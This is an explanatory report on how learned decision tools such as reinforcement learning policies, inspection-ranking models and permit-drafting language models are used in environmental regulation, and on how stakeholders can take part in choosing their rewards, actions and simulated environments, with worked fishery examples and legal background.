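# Participatory and transparent design of AI tools for environmental regulation

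## How learned decision tools work and where environmental regulators use them

Environmental regulators decide how many fish a fleet may land, how much water a dam must release, which factories inspectors visit and which land stays undeveloped. Software now informs some of these decisions. A learned decision tool is software whose recommendations come from optimisation in a simulation or from patterns in data, rather than from hand-written rules. People must first choose what the tool should aim for, how it represents the natural world and which actions it may consider. Participatory design gives stakeholders, the people and groups affected by the activity or the decision, a say in these choices. Transparent design lets outsiders check the choices and the tool's results.

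Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program finds, by trial and error, the actions that bring the most reward over time. A single imaginary fishery can introduce the terms.

### The vocabulary, in one fishery

Without fishing, a fish stock of B tonnes grows by rB(1 − B/K) tonnes a year, where r is the growth rate of a very small stock and K is the largest stock the area can support. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or the stock is crowded, and fastest in between. In this example, r is 0.4 and K is 100,000 tonnes. Each year a regulator sets a quota, and the fleet catches all of it.

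| Term | Meaning | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| State | The information about the system that the tool receives at a given moment | The stock, B |
| Action | A choice open to the tool | The quota, H |
| Transition | The rule that turns this year's state and action into next year's state | Next year's stock = B + 0.4B(1 − B/100,000) − H |
| Reward | The score for one year, which a formula, the reward function, computes | Tonnes caught |
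| Discount factor | The weight γ, from 0 to 1, on next year's reward relative to this year's | At γ = 0.95, 100 tonnes next year count as 95 tonnes now |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action for every state | A quota for every possible stock |

Mathematicians call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process if the state includes everything relevant to predicting the next state. The transition can involve chance, and it then gives probabilities instead of a single number.

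A stock stays level when the catch equals its growth, so the largest steady catch equals the largest possible growth. Growth peaks when the stock is at half of K, where 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.5 gives 10,000 tonnes a year. A tool rewarded only for steady long-run catch therefore holds the stock at 50,000 tonnes and sets a quota of 10,000 tonnes a year. Its policy must also cover every other stock size, and the fastest way to reach the target is to catch only what would otherwise push the stock above 50,000 tonnes. A stock of 70,000 tonnes grows by 8,400, so the quota is 28,400. A stock of 30,000 tonnes gets a quota of zero that year and the next. Those two closed years would matter a great deal to the crews, but they don't affect the tool's score over a long enough run.

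Choosing the discount factor, γ, means judging how much future catches matter. Leaving one more tonne in the water reduces this year's catch by a tonne and adds 1 + r(1 − 2B/K) tonnes next year. This is worthwhile as long as γ times that return exceeds one, so the best stock is (K/2)(1 − (1/γ − 1)/r). With γ at 1, the best stock is 50,000 tonnes. With γ at 0.95, it falls to about 43,400 tonnes, for a yearly catch of about 9,830. Once γ drops below roughly 0.71, the highest-scoring policy is to catch every fish immediately.

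A fishery this simple doesn't need machine learning. For somewhat harder problems, analysts have long used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future and computes the best action for every state. This becomes impractical when there are too many states. A model that tracks twenty age classes of fish, with ten possible levels for each, has 10²⁰. A reinforcement learning program avoids working through them all by trying actions in a simulated environment, which is a model of the natural and social system, and shifting its policy towards the actions that score well. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, did this for walleye, a freshwater sport fish, in Alberta's lakes. Their simulated stock had twenty age classes, and training took six million simulated years, which ran in a little under two hours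 on one commercial graphics processor.

### Three families of tool, and which are in use

Policies optimised in a simulation suit repeated decisions in which each choice affects later options, such as setting quotas, releasing water from dams or choosing the order in which to protect land. A second family of tools ranks sites, firms or complaints by patterns in past data, usually to help inspectors decide where to go first. The third family, language models, drafts and summarises documents such as permits and public comments.

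Regulators have used optimised policies for three decades, though with dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning. The longest-running American case is a duck-hunting programme that began in 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how the programme chooses a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season each year. For mid-continent mallards, the goal is the largest cumulative harvest over the long term. The 2024 surveys found 6.61 million of these mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the policy prescribed a liberal season for 2025. For scaup, another duck, the goal was 95% of the maximum harvest, and a count of 4.07 million birds led to a restrictive season. The US Geological Survey's project page *Adaptive Regulation of Waterfowl Harvests Using Incomplete Survey Information* identifies the method as stochastic dynamic programming,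 which accounts for chance.

The programme is still running, but the legal process around it changed in 2026. Until then, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service opened each season through at least four documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces that yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the models and rules behind the harvest decision need to change. Each memorandum has a 30-day comment period. The new process keeps the existing models and rules, and the Service still decides on harvest every year. Hunters and others will therefore have fewer formal opportunities to object to the model's recommendations, which makes their opportunities to influence the model itself more important.

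Reinforcement learning has not entered regulation in the same way. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues called it "primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea" in environmental decisions in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (2022). That description still fits four years later. The best survey of what regulators use is Henderson's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection* (2026), written for the Environmental Council of the States, an association of American state agencies. Its lists of state, federal and foreign uses contain no quota, dam or reserve policy that came from reinforcement learning. The survey is mostly American, so it may have missed a case elsewhere.

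Research has moved on to larger and more realistic problems. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) is a set of standard test problems, one of which is operating a dam. The action is the amount of water to release, and the reward favours meeting daily demand and avoiding overflow. In simulation, the learned policy prevented overflows much better than the rule-based policies tested. *MARLIN* (2025) simulated a year of operation across California's Central Valley and the Colorado and Columbia rivers. A language model adjusted the weights in the reward as droughts and storms arrived, drawing on a store of documents that included the preferences of 15 water districts. This means that a second piece of software decides from day to day how much each stakeholder preference counts.

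Results for land are less encouraging. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026), a program rearranged land uses to raise the value of the services that ecosystems provide. It achieved only about 66% of the gain of a simple method that picks the best single change at each step. The paper attributes this partly to incomplete training and partly to land-protection data that the program could not fully observe. *Beyond Expected Value* (November 2026) proposes another learning method for choosing conservation areas.

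Ranking tools are more established in daily use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a model that predicts which large producers of hazardous waste are most likely to be breaking the law. Henderson reports that the agency developed it with the University of Chicago, that detection of severe violations had risen by 50% by 2017, and that regulators at every level of government received the model in 2020. Related models for air and water pollution have not yet been deployed.

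How much EPA relies on the hazardous-waste model is less clear. According to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the model is the only deployed use that EPA classes as high-impact in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, a public list required by federal rules. Yet in its October AI strategy, EPA (2025) still described its enforcement-targeting model as a proof of concept, so "deployed" evidently covers different levels of commitment to a tool. Abroad, Canada's environment ministry has an algorithm that, in tests, predicted violations three times as accurately as earlier methods, and Chile's environmental regulator uses one model to sort complaints and another to predict their severity.

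Many of the state uses Henderson lists involve language models, most of which work inside the agency. South Carolina is developing a tool that drafts renewals of minor wastewater permits for staff to revise. Henderson says in one place that it cuts the work from 100 hours to 15 minutes, and in another, based on user testing, from between 15 and 35 hours to two and a half, so the saving is probably real but its size is unclear. Virginia has finished a trial in which software reviewed old permit applications for completeness and technical merit. One of EPA's regional offices is piloting a model that summarises public comments and drafts replies. The National Law Review reports that EPA does not class that pilot as high-impact because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. This reasoning somewhat understates the risk, because if a summary leaves out a minority's objection, the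 official who makes the decision may never read it.

### Adaptive management

The duck programme is an example of adaptive management, in which managers make a decision, monitor the result, update their model and decide again on a fixed cycle. Every year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service re-estimates its population models using new data from aerial surveys, leg bands and hunters' questionnaires, then computes a new policy. It does this because it cannot know in advance what each season's conditions will be, such as the number of prairie ponds, which changes with the weather and affects how well ducks breed.

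In the formal version, the manager faces a Markov decision process with an uncertain transition. Analysts write down several candidate models, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as results arrive. Suppose the fishery's managers think r is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.2. If r is 0.2, the stock can never grow by more than 5,000 tonnes a year, and a fixed quota of 10,000 tonnes would exhaust a stock of 50,000 in the ninth year. Starting from that stock and catch, the model with r at 0.4 predicts 50,000 tonnes next year, and the other predicts 45,000. A survey then finds 46,000, with a typical error of 4,000. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the probability that r is 0.4 falls from 50% to about 38%, so the next quota should be lower.

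Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that reinforcement learning has the same structure as formal adaptive management. Both have states, actions and rewards, and both use experience to improve a policy that aims to maximise the sum of future rewards. Formal adaptive management learns which model of nature is right, whereas "model-free" reinforcement learning never predicts the next state and learns only which actions have led to high rewards in which circumstances. An experienced manager who cuts the quota after a bad year without consulting an equation is doing something similar.

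The similarity is limited in practice because trial and error takes a great many trials, and a regulator who sets one quota a year has made only about thirty since 1995. The learning therefore has to happen mostly in a simulated environment, or from historical records where enough of them exist. Someone still has to choose the simulator's assumptions about nature, which in adaptive management would be set out as rival models. A policy trained in only one simulated environment also tends to fit its smallest details and fail when conditions differ slightly, so Chapman and colleagues recommend training across many variants.

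Climate change makes the choice of assumptions harder for both methods because the transition changes over time. Older methods can handle this when someone specifies how it changes. NECASC (2023), a report for the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center, used dynamic programming to solve a harvest model with the same kind of growth as the fishery above. The model was roughly matched to mallards, and r and K changed over 50 years. Doing the same for a whole ecosystem is harder, and the case for reinforcement learning is strongest there.

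### Who holds power over the tool

Chapman and colleagues (2022) argue that the designers of such tools hold three kinds of power, a scheme they adapt from the political theorist Steven Lukes. Designers have power over the decision because they choose the reward function. A designer who rewards only tonnes caught puts the fleet's interests above those of everyone who wants more fish left in the sea. Designers also have power over the agenda because they determine which kinds of reward and simulated environment anyone can consider. If the software accepts rewards for only a single stock, it cannot accommodate a proposal to count seabirds.

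The remaining kind of power, which Chapman and colleagues call world-making, is power over what counts as real. The model describes the imaginary fishery with a single number. It leaves out the ages of the fish, the birds and the harbour towns, and the only action it allows is setting a quota. If someone would prefer to close the spawning grounds for a season, that option is never compared with a quota, because the model cannot represent it. People who see only the final recommendation may mistake this simplified fishery for a description of the real one.

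As an account of modelling, this is hard to dispute. The claim that reinforcement learning makes these problems worse than older models did is more debatable. Chapman and colleagues concede that the problems are not specific to reinforcement learning. They base the comparison mainly on opacity, arguing that people are less able to query a learned policy than an analytical model, which gives more power to whoever defined the problem.

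The older models' record on world-making is no better and arguably worse. On the Tallapoosa River, below a hydropower dam, a decade of adaptive management had to balance several species, boating, water temperature and the dam's revenue. Chapman and colleagues recount in the 2023 paper that the analysts reduced all this to three states and four patterns of water release, because their mathematical methods could not handle more. The duck programme offers four kinds of season. Reinforcement learning loosens this constraint, which weakens designers' best excuse for leaving things out. If they could include seabirds but don't, others can challenge that choice.

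Analysts had power over the agenda before machine learning too. Fishery scientists commonly compare harvest rules by simulating each one, which is called management strategy evaluation. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that this procedure can compare only the rules that analysts thought to list at the start. A learning program searches a far wider range. But in the older procedure, stakeholders usually help define the measures of success, a step that the walleye study left out of its scope. A wider search does not make up for leaving stakeholders out of the choice of goals.

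The claim is strongest for opacity, though this depends on the size of the problem. The walleye policies took one or two measurements as input, so the researchers could plot them as curves and read off the fishing rate for any stock. One curve unexpectedly showed the fishing rate falling as an already large stock grew. The researchers found the reason by following simulated years one at a time. After an exceptional year for young fish, the policy halted fishing until that generation had grown, then set a rate high enough to catch most of it. An outsider with the code and the simulated environment can therefore query a learned policy, but doing so takes effort and skill. A policy with fifty inputs could not be plotted as a curve. The duck policy, by contrast, is a published table that a hunter can look up, although the table does not give the reasons for its entries either.

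The same study suggests that regulators can often avoid the problem. A simple rule with three numbers did as well as the neural networks when the goal was the largest total catch, and a constant fishing rate, the simplest rule of all, did as well when the goal was a stable catch. The learned policy did better, by about 30%, only when anglers valued nothing but large fish and the policy received the average weight of the fish as well as the size of the stock. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a comparison before accepting a policy that is hard to explain.

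When policies were scored on total catch, some that kept fishing steady earned nearly the same score as others that alternated bursts of heavy fishing with pauses. The difference would matter to a processing plant or a crew with a mortgage. In such a case, the algorithm and its settings determine which policy is chosen, without any stakeholder having made the decision. Older types of optimised rules have this weakness too. Reinforcement learning adds to it because researchers often alter the reward during training to help the program learn, a practice called reward shaping, and the altered formula may not be the one that people agreed to.

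Chapman and colleagues also expected the need for computing power to shift influence towards large technology companies. The walleye policies needed one graphics processor for an afternoon at most, and the code is open to anyone. Larger systems will cost more, but the need for hardware does not by itself put a company in control of the work. Control over the code and the simulated environment matters more, especially if a vendor keeps either secret.

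## Deciding who takes part and what they can change

Designers have less power over the reward, the agenda and the model when other people have a say in them. A regulator therefore has to decide who gets a say and how far it extends. These decisions can settle much of the outcome before the first meeting, even though they look administrative.

### Setting up the process

The first step is to list everyone who can affect the decision or be affected by it. *An applied methodology for stakeholder identification in transdisciplinary research* (Leventon, Fleskens and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for making such a list, designed for 17 European sites with soil problems such as erosion and contamination. The researchers in charge of the sites were mainly physical scientists. Some had no local contacts, and others risked involving only people they already knew, which tends to miss those who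 are remote or less obvious. The method uses a questionnaire and snowball sampling, in which each person reached suggests others. For a soil problem, the list might include foresters, water managers and tourism businesses as well as farmers, and also people who deny that there is a problem. Leventon and colleagues want the list ready before the research begins, because people who join later find that others have already defined the problem.

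Snowball sampling finds only people whom someone thinks to mention. In the imaginary fishery, the fleet's association would name the fish processors, and the processors might name the port, but possibly nobody would name the families who fish from the shore for food. Prell, Hubacek and Reed, in *Stakeholder Analysis and Social Network Analysis in Natural Resource Management*, analysed the social network of stakeholders in England's Peak District National Park to find which people and groups were central. The same kind of analysis can also show who is barely connected. It will miss people with no connections, so a regulator has to look for them where they live or fish, by visiting landing sites, checking licence records or knocking on doors near the harbour.

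Designers of AI systems rarely go this far. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 projects and found that most recruited the system's users or the people who supply and label its data, usually through organisations. They also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One had left out a group because including it could have added years to the study, and afterwards thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but projects outside universities also run short of time and money.

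The regulator then sets the number of seats and the pay. If the panel decides by majority, a group with two seats out of eleven can speak but will lose any vote in which the other members oppose it. If the panel only advises, it matters more that each distinct interest has at least one seat. Pay affects who can keep coming. A crew member loses a day's earnings by attending, while a processing company's lobbyist is paid to be there. A researcher whom Kim and colleagues interviewed stressed that community organisations need money for staff and coordination as well as fees for the people who attend.

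Finally, the regulator states in writing which parts of the tool are open to change. For the fishery, the panel might choose the discount factor within a stated range, have to approve any change to the reward function, and advise on the state and the simulated environment. The statement should also specify whether the panel may add actions, such as closing the spawning grounds for a season, and whether it may recommend using no learned tool. If the regulator has already ruled that out, it should tell people before they commit their time.

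### Degrees of participation

A written statement of this kind fixes how much power participants have. The usual scale for measuring that power comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Arnstein drew on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, for which she had been an adviser. Her ladder has eight rungs, of which she classed the lowest two as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power.

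| Rung | What participants can do | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | Crews sit on a committee that exists to advertise the tool |
| Therapy | Receive treatment for their supposed faults | Officials run sessions to cure crews of distrusting models |
| Informing | Learn what officials have decided | A leaflet explains the quota |
| Consultation | Give opinions | A survey asks about the quota, and officials may ignore it |
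| Placation | Advise from a few seats | Two crew members join a board of eleven |
| Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | The reward function changes only if both sides agree |
| Delegated power | Hold a majority, or a veto, on specified matters | Residents and crews hold most seats on the board that sets the reward |
| Citizen control | Run the programme | A harbour cooperative owns the tool and hires the modellers |

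In Philadelphia, community leaders reached what Arnstein called partnership with the city. The city hastily called a meeting to ask them to endorse a funding application of more than 400 pages, but they refused and rewrote the part on participation. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid leaders $7 a meeting and covered the salaries of its own planners. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences, although the council kept a final veto. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when, as in Philadelphia, an organised community could hold its leaders to account, pay them for their time, and hire and dismiss its own technicians. A panel judging a learned tool badly needs such technicians, because otherwise it depends on the designers to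 tell it what the tool could do differently.

Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, and in all but one of those cities, angry residents had demanded it.

The ladder is limited because it treats citizens as one uniform group facing another, as Arnstein acknowledged. In the fishery, giving the crews control would put them at the top of the ladder and leave the birdwatchers at the bottom. A regulator has to ask which rung each group is on for each decision.

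### How much power participants usually get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for part of this problem. It uses four questions about a project: why it needs participation, what participants can influence, who is involved and what form participation takes. Each answer falls on a four-point scale. Designers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing options that the designers have set, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process and decide how it runs. A project can score differently on each question. For example, a regulator might choose every member of a panel itself but let the panel rewrite the reward function.

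To see what happens in practice, the researchers searched computing publications for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80, coded each against the framework, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance its inputs or its objective (the reward function in reinforcement learning). Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people for preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

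The zero partly reflects how the sample was defined, as Delgado and colleagues point out, because a project that had rejected AI would not have counted as an AI project. The sample also consists of published research, so agencies' own practices could be better or worse. *The urban right to AI* (2026) still describes consultation without shared authority as common, though it relies on earlier literature and offers no new count.

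In interviews, researchers said they wanted to give participants more power but were limited by deadlines, budgets and managers' targets, which helps explain the pattern. One admitted that participation often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, at least when designers take people's knowledge and give nothing back, or when a token exercise takes the place of a stronger one.

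Many projects also replaced the affected people with proxies. Some asked teachers to answer for children, and some used design specialists as intermediaries between the public and the programmers. Others trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to cast votes on their behalf. MARLIN similarly uses a language model to weigh water districts' preferences for them. One interviewee saw participants change their priorities during the exercise as they began to consider other people's needs. Votes cast by a model trained on their first answers would have continued to reflect views they no longer held.

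### Panels, open comment and random selection

The regulator also has to choose a format.

| Format | Main costs | Whom it tends to miss | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small representative panel | Pay, facilitation and technical help, often for months | People without an organisation | Detailed choices, such as the terms of the reward function |
| Open public comment | Staff time to read and answer; commenters' unpaid time | People who never see the notice or can't follow the documents | Errors, missing facts and legal objections |
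| Randomly selected citizens | Mass invitations, pay, travel and teaching | Small groups with a large stake | Broad questions of value, such as how much future catches count |

Panels, such as the one for horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, suit learned decision tools because members can meet repeatedly and come to understand the model. Open comment periods reach far more people but usually come after a draft exists. The main obstacles to changing a tool at that stage are the timetable and officials who have already defended the draft to their superiors.

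Random selection avoids relying on self-appointed spokespeople or the designers' own contacts, but it is expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned, wrote to 30,000 households to find about 110 members and cost roughly half a million pounds. Random selection can also miss the people with most to lose. If 500 people in a region of one million work in the fishery, a random panel of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Organisers can reserve seats for the crews, but those members are then representatives, which raises the usual questions about who chose them.

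An agency can combine these formats. A randomly selected group could choose the discount factor, since it concerns everyone's future, and a panel could negotiate the reward function. The public could then test the draft through open comment before it takes effect. A small agency setting one quota will probably manage only the panel and the comment period.

### What the law requires

American law guarantees much less than this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that makes a rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments and explain its final decision, and courts expect it to answer significant objections. The act exempts internal procedures and general statements of policy. The public could comment on a quota issued as a rule, but might never get to comment on software that ranks factories for inspection. Disclosure law determines whether people can at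 least see such software.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires a study of effects and alternatives before major federal actions that would significantly affect the environment. When an agency announces a full study, it must invite comments on alternatives and impacts. Much of the remaining procedure now varies by agency, because the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations in 2025. Once an agency has studied the effects, the act allows it to choose a harmful option.

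In Europe, the Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, participation and a hearing in court. For permits covering listed activities, participation must come early, "when all options are open", and the authority must take due account of the result. For general regulations, governments need only strive to promote participation. The timing rule for permits is stricter than what most of the projects Delgado and colleagues studied did in practice. But a government can comply with it, as with both American laws, without going beyond consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

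Indigenous peoples have stronger claims, because they are often governments or treaty partners as well as stakeholders. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The declaration is not legally binding, but treaties can be. In Washington State, a federal court ruled in 1974 that treaties entitle the tribes that signed them to up to half of the harvestable salmon, and the tribes and the state now manage the fishery together. A tool for setting quotas there needs the tribes' agreement, and surveying them or giving them one seat on a panel would not reflect their role as co-managers.

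The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to control their traditional knowledge. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply this idea to data. They cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, but are not legally binding. A simulated environment may use records of harvests, fishing grounds or burial sites, and these can't be withdrawn once others have copied them. Protecting such records conflicts with publishing everything so that outsiders can check it. One workable compromise is for the Indigenous nation to hold the sensitive data and let reviewers run their tests under its supervision.

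### EPA's 2026 proposal on air permits

Governments can also lower the legal minimum for public participation. Under the Clean Air Act, states review new sources of air pollution before construction. A source is "minor" if its potential emissions are below the thresholds for major ones. Oil & Gas Watch's *Under Trump plan, states could slash public participation for many air permits* (2026) lists compressor stations, gas processing plants and possibly data centres' diesel generators as examples. Since 1973, federal regulations have required states to advertise a proposed approval, make the application and the agency's analysis available, and accept comments for 30 days. In July 2026, EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) proposed dropping this requirement for minor sources and letting state and local agencies decide whether to consult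 the public.

EPA's main reason is legal. The act requires regulation of minor sources only "as necessary" to achieve national air quality standards. It spells out public participation for major sources but not for minor ones, and EPA concludes that it has no power to require it for minor ones. EPA also cites meetings with state and local agencies in 2022 and 2023. Many agencies said they did not offer 30 days of comment on every minor project, and some doubted they had the staff to do so. Agencies also reported that small projects drew few comments, most of little use, and warned that too many trivial notices could discourage people from taking part at all. Supporters also expect faster approvals, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

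The proposal would not change the rules for major sources. A state that wanted to cut participation would still have to hold a public process on that change and get EPA's approval. In Indian country, federal rules require participation on draft permits for minor sources, and EPA has asked whether it should revise those rules separately.

Nearly 200 groups jointly objected to the proposal. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026) reports that their submission gives nearly 50 examples of public input strengthening permits, for instance by adding pollution controls or improving monitoring. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation* (2026) adds that commenters catch errors in how emissions are calculated and sources are classified.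 The Network is most concerned about "synthetic minor" sources, which are large enough to count as major but accept enforceable limits that keep them below the threshold. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complains that EPA has not published the data behind its assertions. Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*, reports that EPA had received more than 4,200 comments when the comment period closed on August 21 and had not finalized the proposal as of October 6.

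Neither side's evidence shows how often comments matter. The coalition chose examples where comments had succeeded, and the agencies were describing their own workload. But the workload argument supports an exemption for trivial projects much better than it supports ending the federal minimum for synthetic minor sources, where the main question is whether the limits are realistic. EPA also concedes that permits issued without public comment may face more challenges later, when some of the same facilities need operating permits. The change would matter more if states began to draft air permits with software, as South Carolina plans to do for wastewater, because a neighbour who knows how often a facility's generators run might be the only outsider able to spot a wrong figure.

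### Token participation and capture

Some critics think participation mostly lends approval to decisions already made, so keeping the comment period would not satisfy them. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents on a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and on police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. They argue that agencies record participation as things they can count, such as meetings held and comments received, and lose objections to a tool's existence because those objections don't fit these measures.

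Allegheny County cited six project meetings as evidence of community engagement. The outside participants named in an evaluation were professionals and organisations, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whom the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input. When residents later told the council that the technology was racially biased, a councilmember answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, treating a charge of discrimination as one preference among several.

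This evidence can show what a record leaves out, but not what officials learned in the meetings. The account of the Detroit council's discussion comes from a radio station's report, which may also have omitted things. The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common the problem is. Still, an environmental agency could easily repeat Allegheny's mistake by inviting fishing associations and conservation charities and calling them the community.

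Oakland has the strongest safeguard of the three. Before approving surveillance technology, its council must consider a citizen commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Detroit's later ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote, but lets the police define the emergencies that suspend these requirements. A regulator adopting the same safeguard for a dam or a quota would need to fund the panel's staff, set deadlines for handing over documents, and define in advance what counts as a drought or a collapse in fish stocks. It should also publish a written answer to every recommendation, including any against using the tool.

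The opposite criticism is that participation works too well for those who are organised. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in 1965, which is that a few firms with a great deal at stake will pay to influence a decision, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner and two colleagues found in 2011 that industry dominated both the formal comments and the earlier informal contacts on 90 EPA rules about toxic air pollutants. Arnstein recorded a similar worry at the local level, that "hustlers" from within a poor community could exploit the community as readily as outsiders had. Learned decision tools are open to this kind of influence because a small change to one weight in the reward function can move a quota every year, and few people would notice.

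The usual safeguards against undue influence on a panel are balanced membership, declarations of who pays each member, fixed terms, and a public log of meetings held before the draft is published. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many committees that advise US federal agencies to have balanced membership and generally open meetings. It also helps to pay members who have no employer supporting their participation, and to select members at random, since nobody can lobby them before knowing who they are.

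Safeguards against officials ignoring a panel can conflict with safeguards against interest groups capturing it. A panel with a veto is harder to ignore, but that power gives interest groups more reason to capture it. Choosing members at random makes capture difficult, but no organised group will then back the panel if officials ignore its advice. It seems safest to give a panel with balanced seats binding power over a few named parts of the tool, such as the reward function. The written terms should also specify what happens in a deadlock. If last year's quota carries over, members who prefer it can keep it by refusing to agree.

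## Building the simulated environment with the people who know it

A panel that controls the reward function can still never see the option its members want, because the simulated environment leaves it out. What to include often depends on facts that people who spend time on the water know better than modellers do.

Suppose the crews in the imaginary fishery know that trawling on the spawning grounds each spring scatters the fish before they breed, which lowers the growth rate r from 0.4 to 0.3. The model leaves out seasons and the effect of fishing location on breeding, so analysts who fit it to survey data would estimate r at 0.3 and treat it as a property of the species. The largest steady catch, rK/4, would then be 7,500 tonnes a year, and the tool would recommend that quota indefinitely. Closing the grounds each spring would restore r to 0.4 and raise the largest steady catch to 10,000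 tonnes a year.

To find the extra 2,500 tonnes, the tool needs the closure as an action, the season as part of the state, and a link from spring trawling to growth. More computing power would not make up for leaving these out. Adding only the action would not help either, because without the link a closure would appear to have no benefit. The crews therefore need to be involved while modellers are still deciding what to include. The main methods of participatory modelling differ in what participants produce, which may be a diagram, a map with numbers, or their own behaviour in a game.

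### Causal diagrams and group model building

Group model building grew out of system dynamics, an approach to simulation that describes the world as stocks, flows and feedback. A facilitator helps a group agree on the problem, list the quantities that matter and join them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

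The group then looks for loops. In the fishery, more fish bring bigger catches, bigger catches attract more boats, and more boats leave fewer fish. That loop has one minus sign, and any loop with an odd number of them counteracts a change. A fish processor might add that scarce fish fetch a higher price, which encourages more fishing and makes fish scarcer still. This loop has two minus signs, and any loop with an even number amplifies a change, so a modeller who left out prices would miss one way the stock could collapse.

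Modellers next write an equation for each arrow in the diagram, because a quota can't be calculated from the diagram alone. They then run the model and show participants the results. Participants check whether the simulated past resembles the one they remember, and if it doesn't, everyone returns to the diagram.

Organisers have to decide whether people should draw models together or alone. *A System of Systems of Mental Health in Cities* describes a workshop where groups of people from different countries and professions built separate models, which were then merged into one. *Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems* describes a method in which each person first maps the same set of variables alone, so researchers can compare the maps, identify the differences and discuss them before the team builds a shared version.

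Starting with individuals takes longer but suits a contested regulation better. In a mixed group, a confident scientist or boat owner can decide on an arrow before a deckhand has spoken, and the finished diagram will not show that anyone disagreed. The fixed list of variables also limits what people can draw, since nobody can add a link from the spawning grounds if the list leaves them out. The list should therefore be drawn from open interviews held beforehand.

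### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram with nodes for concepts, arrows for causes and a number, usually from −1 to 1, for the strength of each arrow. People can describe the strengths in words such as "weak" or "strong", which analysts convert to numbers. *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* used these maps to record how people with a stake in fisheries think the system works.

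Suppose a crew member draws a map linking three concepts, which are fishing, the fish stock and seabirds. Fishing reduces the stock (−0.6), and a larger stock attracts more fishing (0.4) and feeds more seabirds (0.7). Each concept has a level between 0 and 1. To update a concept's level, an analyst multiplies the level of each cause by the strength of its arrow, adds the results, and converts the sum x into a new level with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps it in that range.

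| Concept | Level now | Cause × strength | Sum | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 0.8 | Stock: 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Fish stock | 0.5 | Fishing: 0.8 × −0.6 | −0.48 | 0.38 |
| Seabirds | 0.5 | Stock: 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The seabirds' level rises although the stock falls, partly because the update uses the stock's old level and partly because the formula turns a sum of zero into 0.5. A single level therefore means little on its own, so analysts compare runs. If fishing starts at 0.4 rather than 0.8, the stock's new level is 0.44 rather than 0.38. One update later, the seabirds' level is 0.58 rather than 0.57. Analysts usually repeat the update until the levels settle. Some versions of the rule also add each concept's previous level to its sum.

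The map doesn't give amounts in tonnes or times in years, so a tool cannot learn a quota from it. It is useful earlier in the design process, when it can show modellers which states and links people consider important. It is also easy enough to collect from hundreds of people.

### Role-play and agent-based simulation

People often can't describe the rules they follow, or would rather not. Companion modelling, which French researchers developed in the 1990s, lets them act out their decisions instead. It combines role-playing games with agent-based simulation, in which each simulated person follows their own rules and the overall result comes from what they all do.

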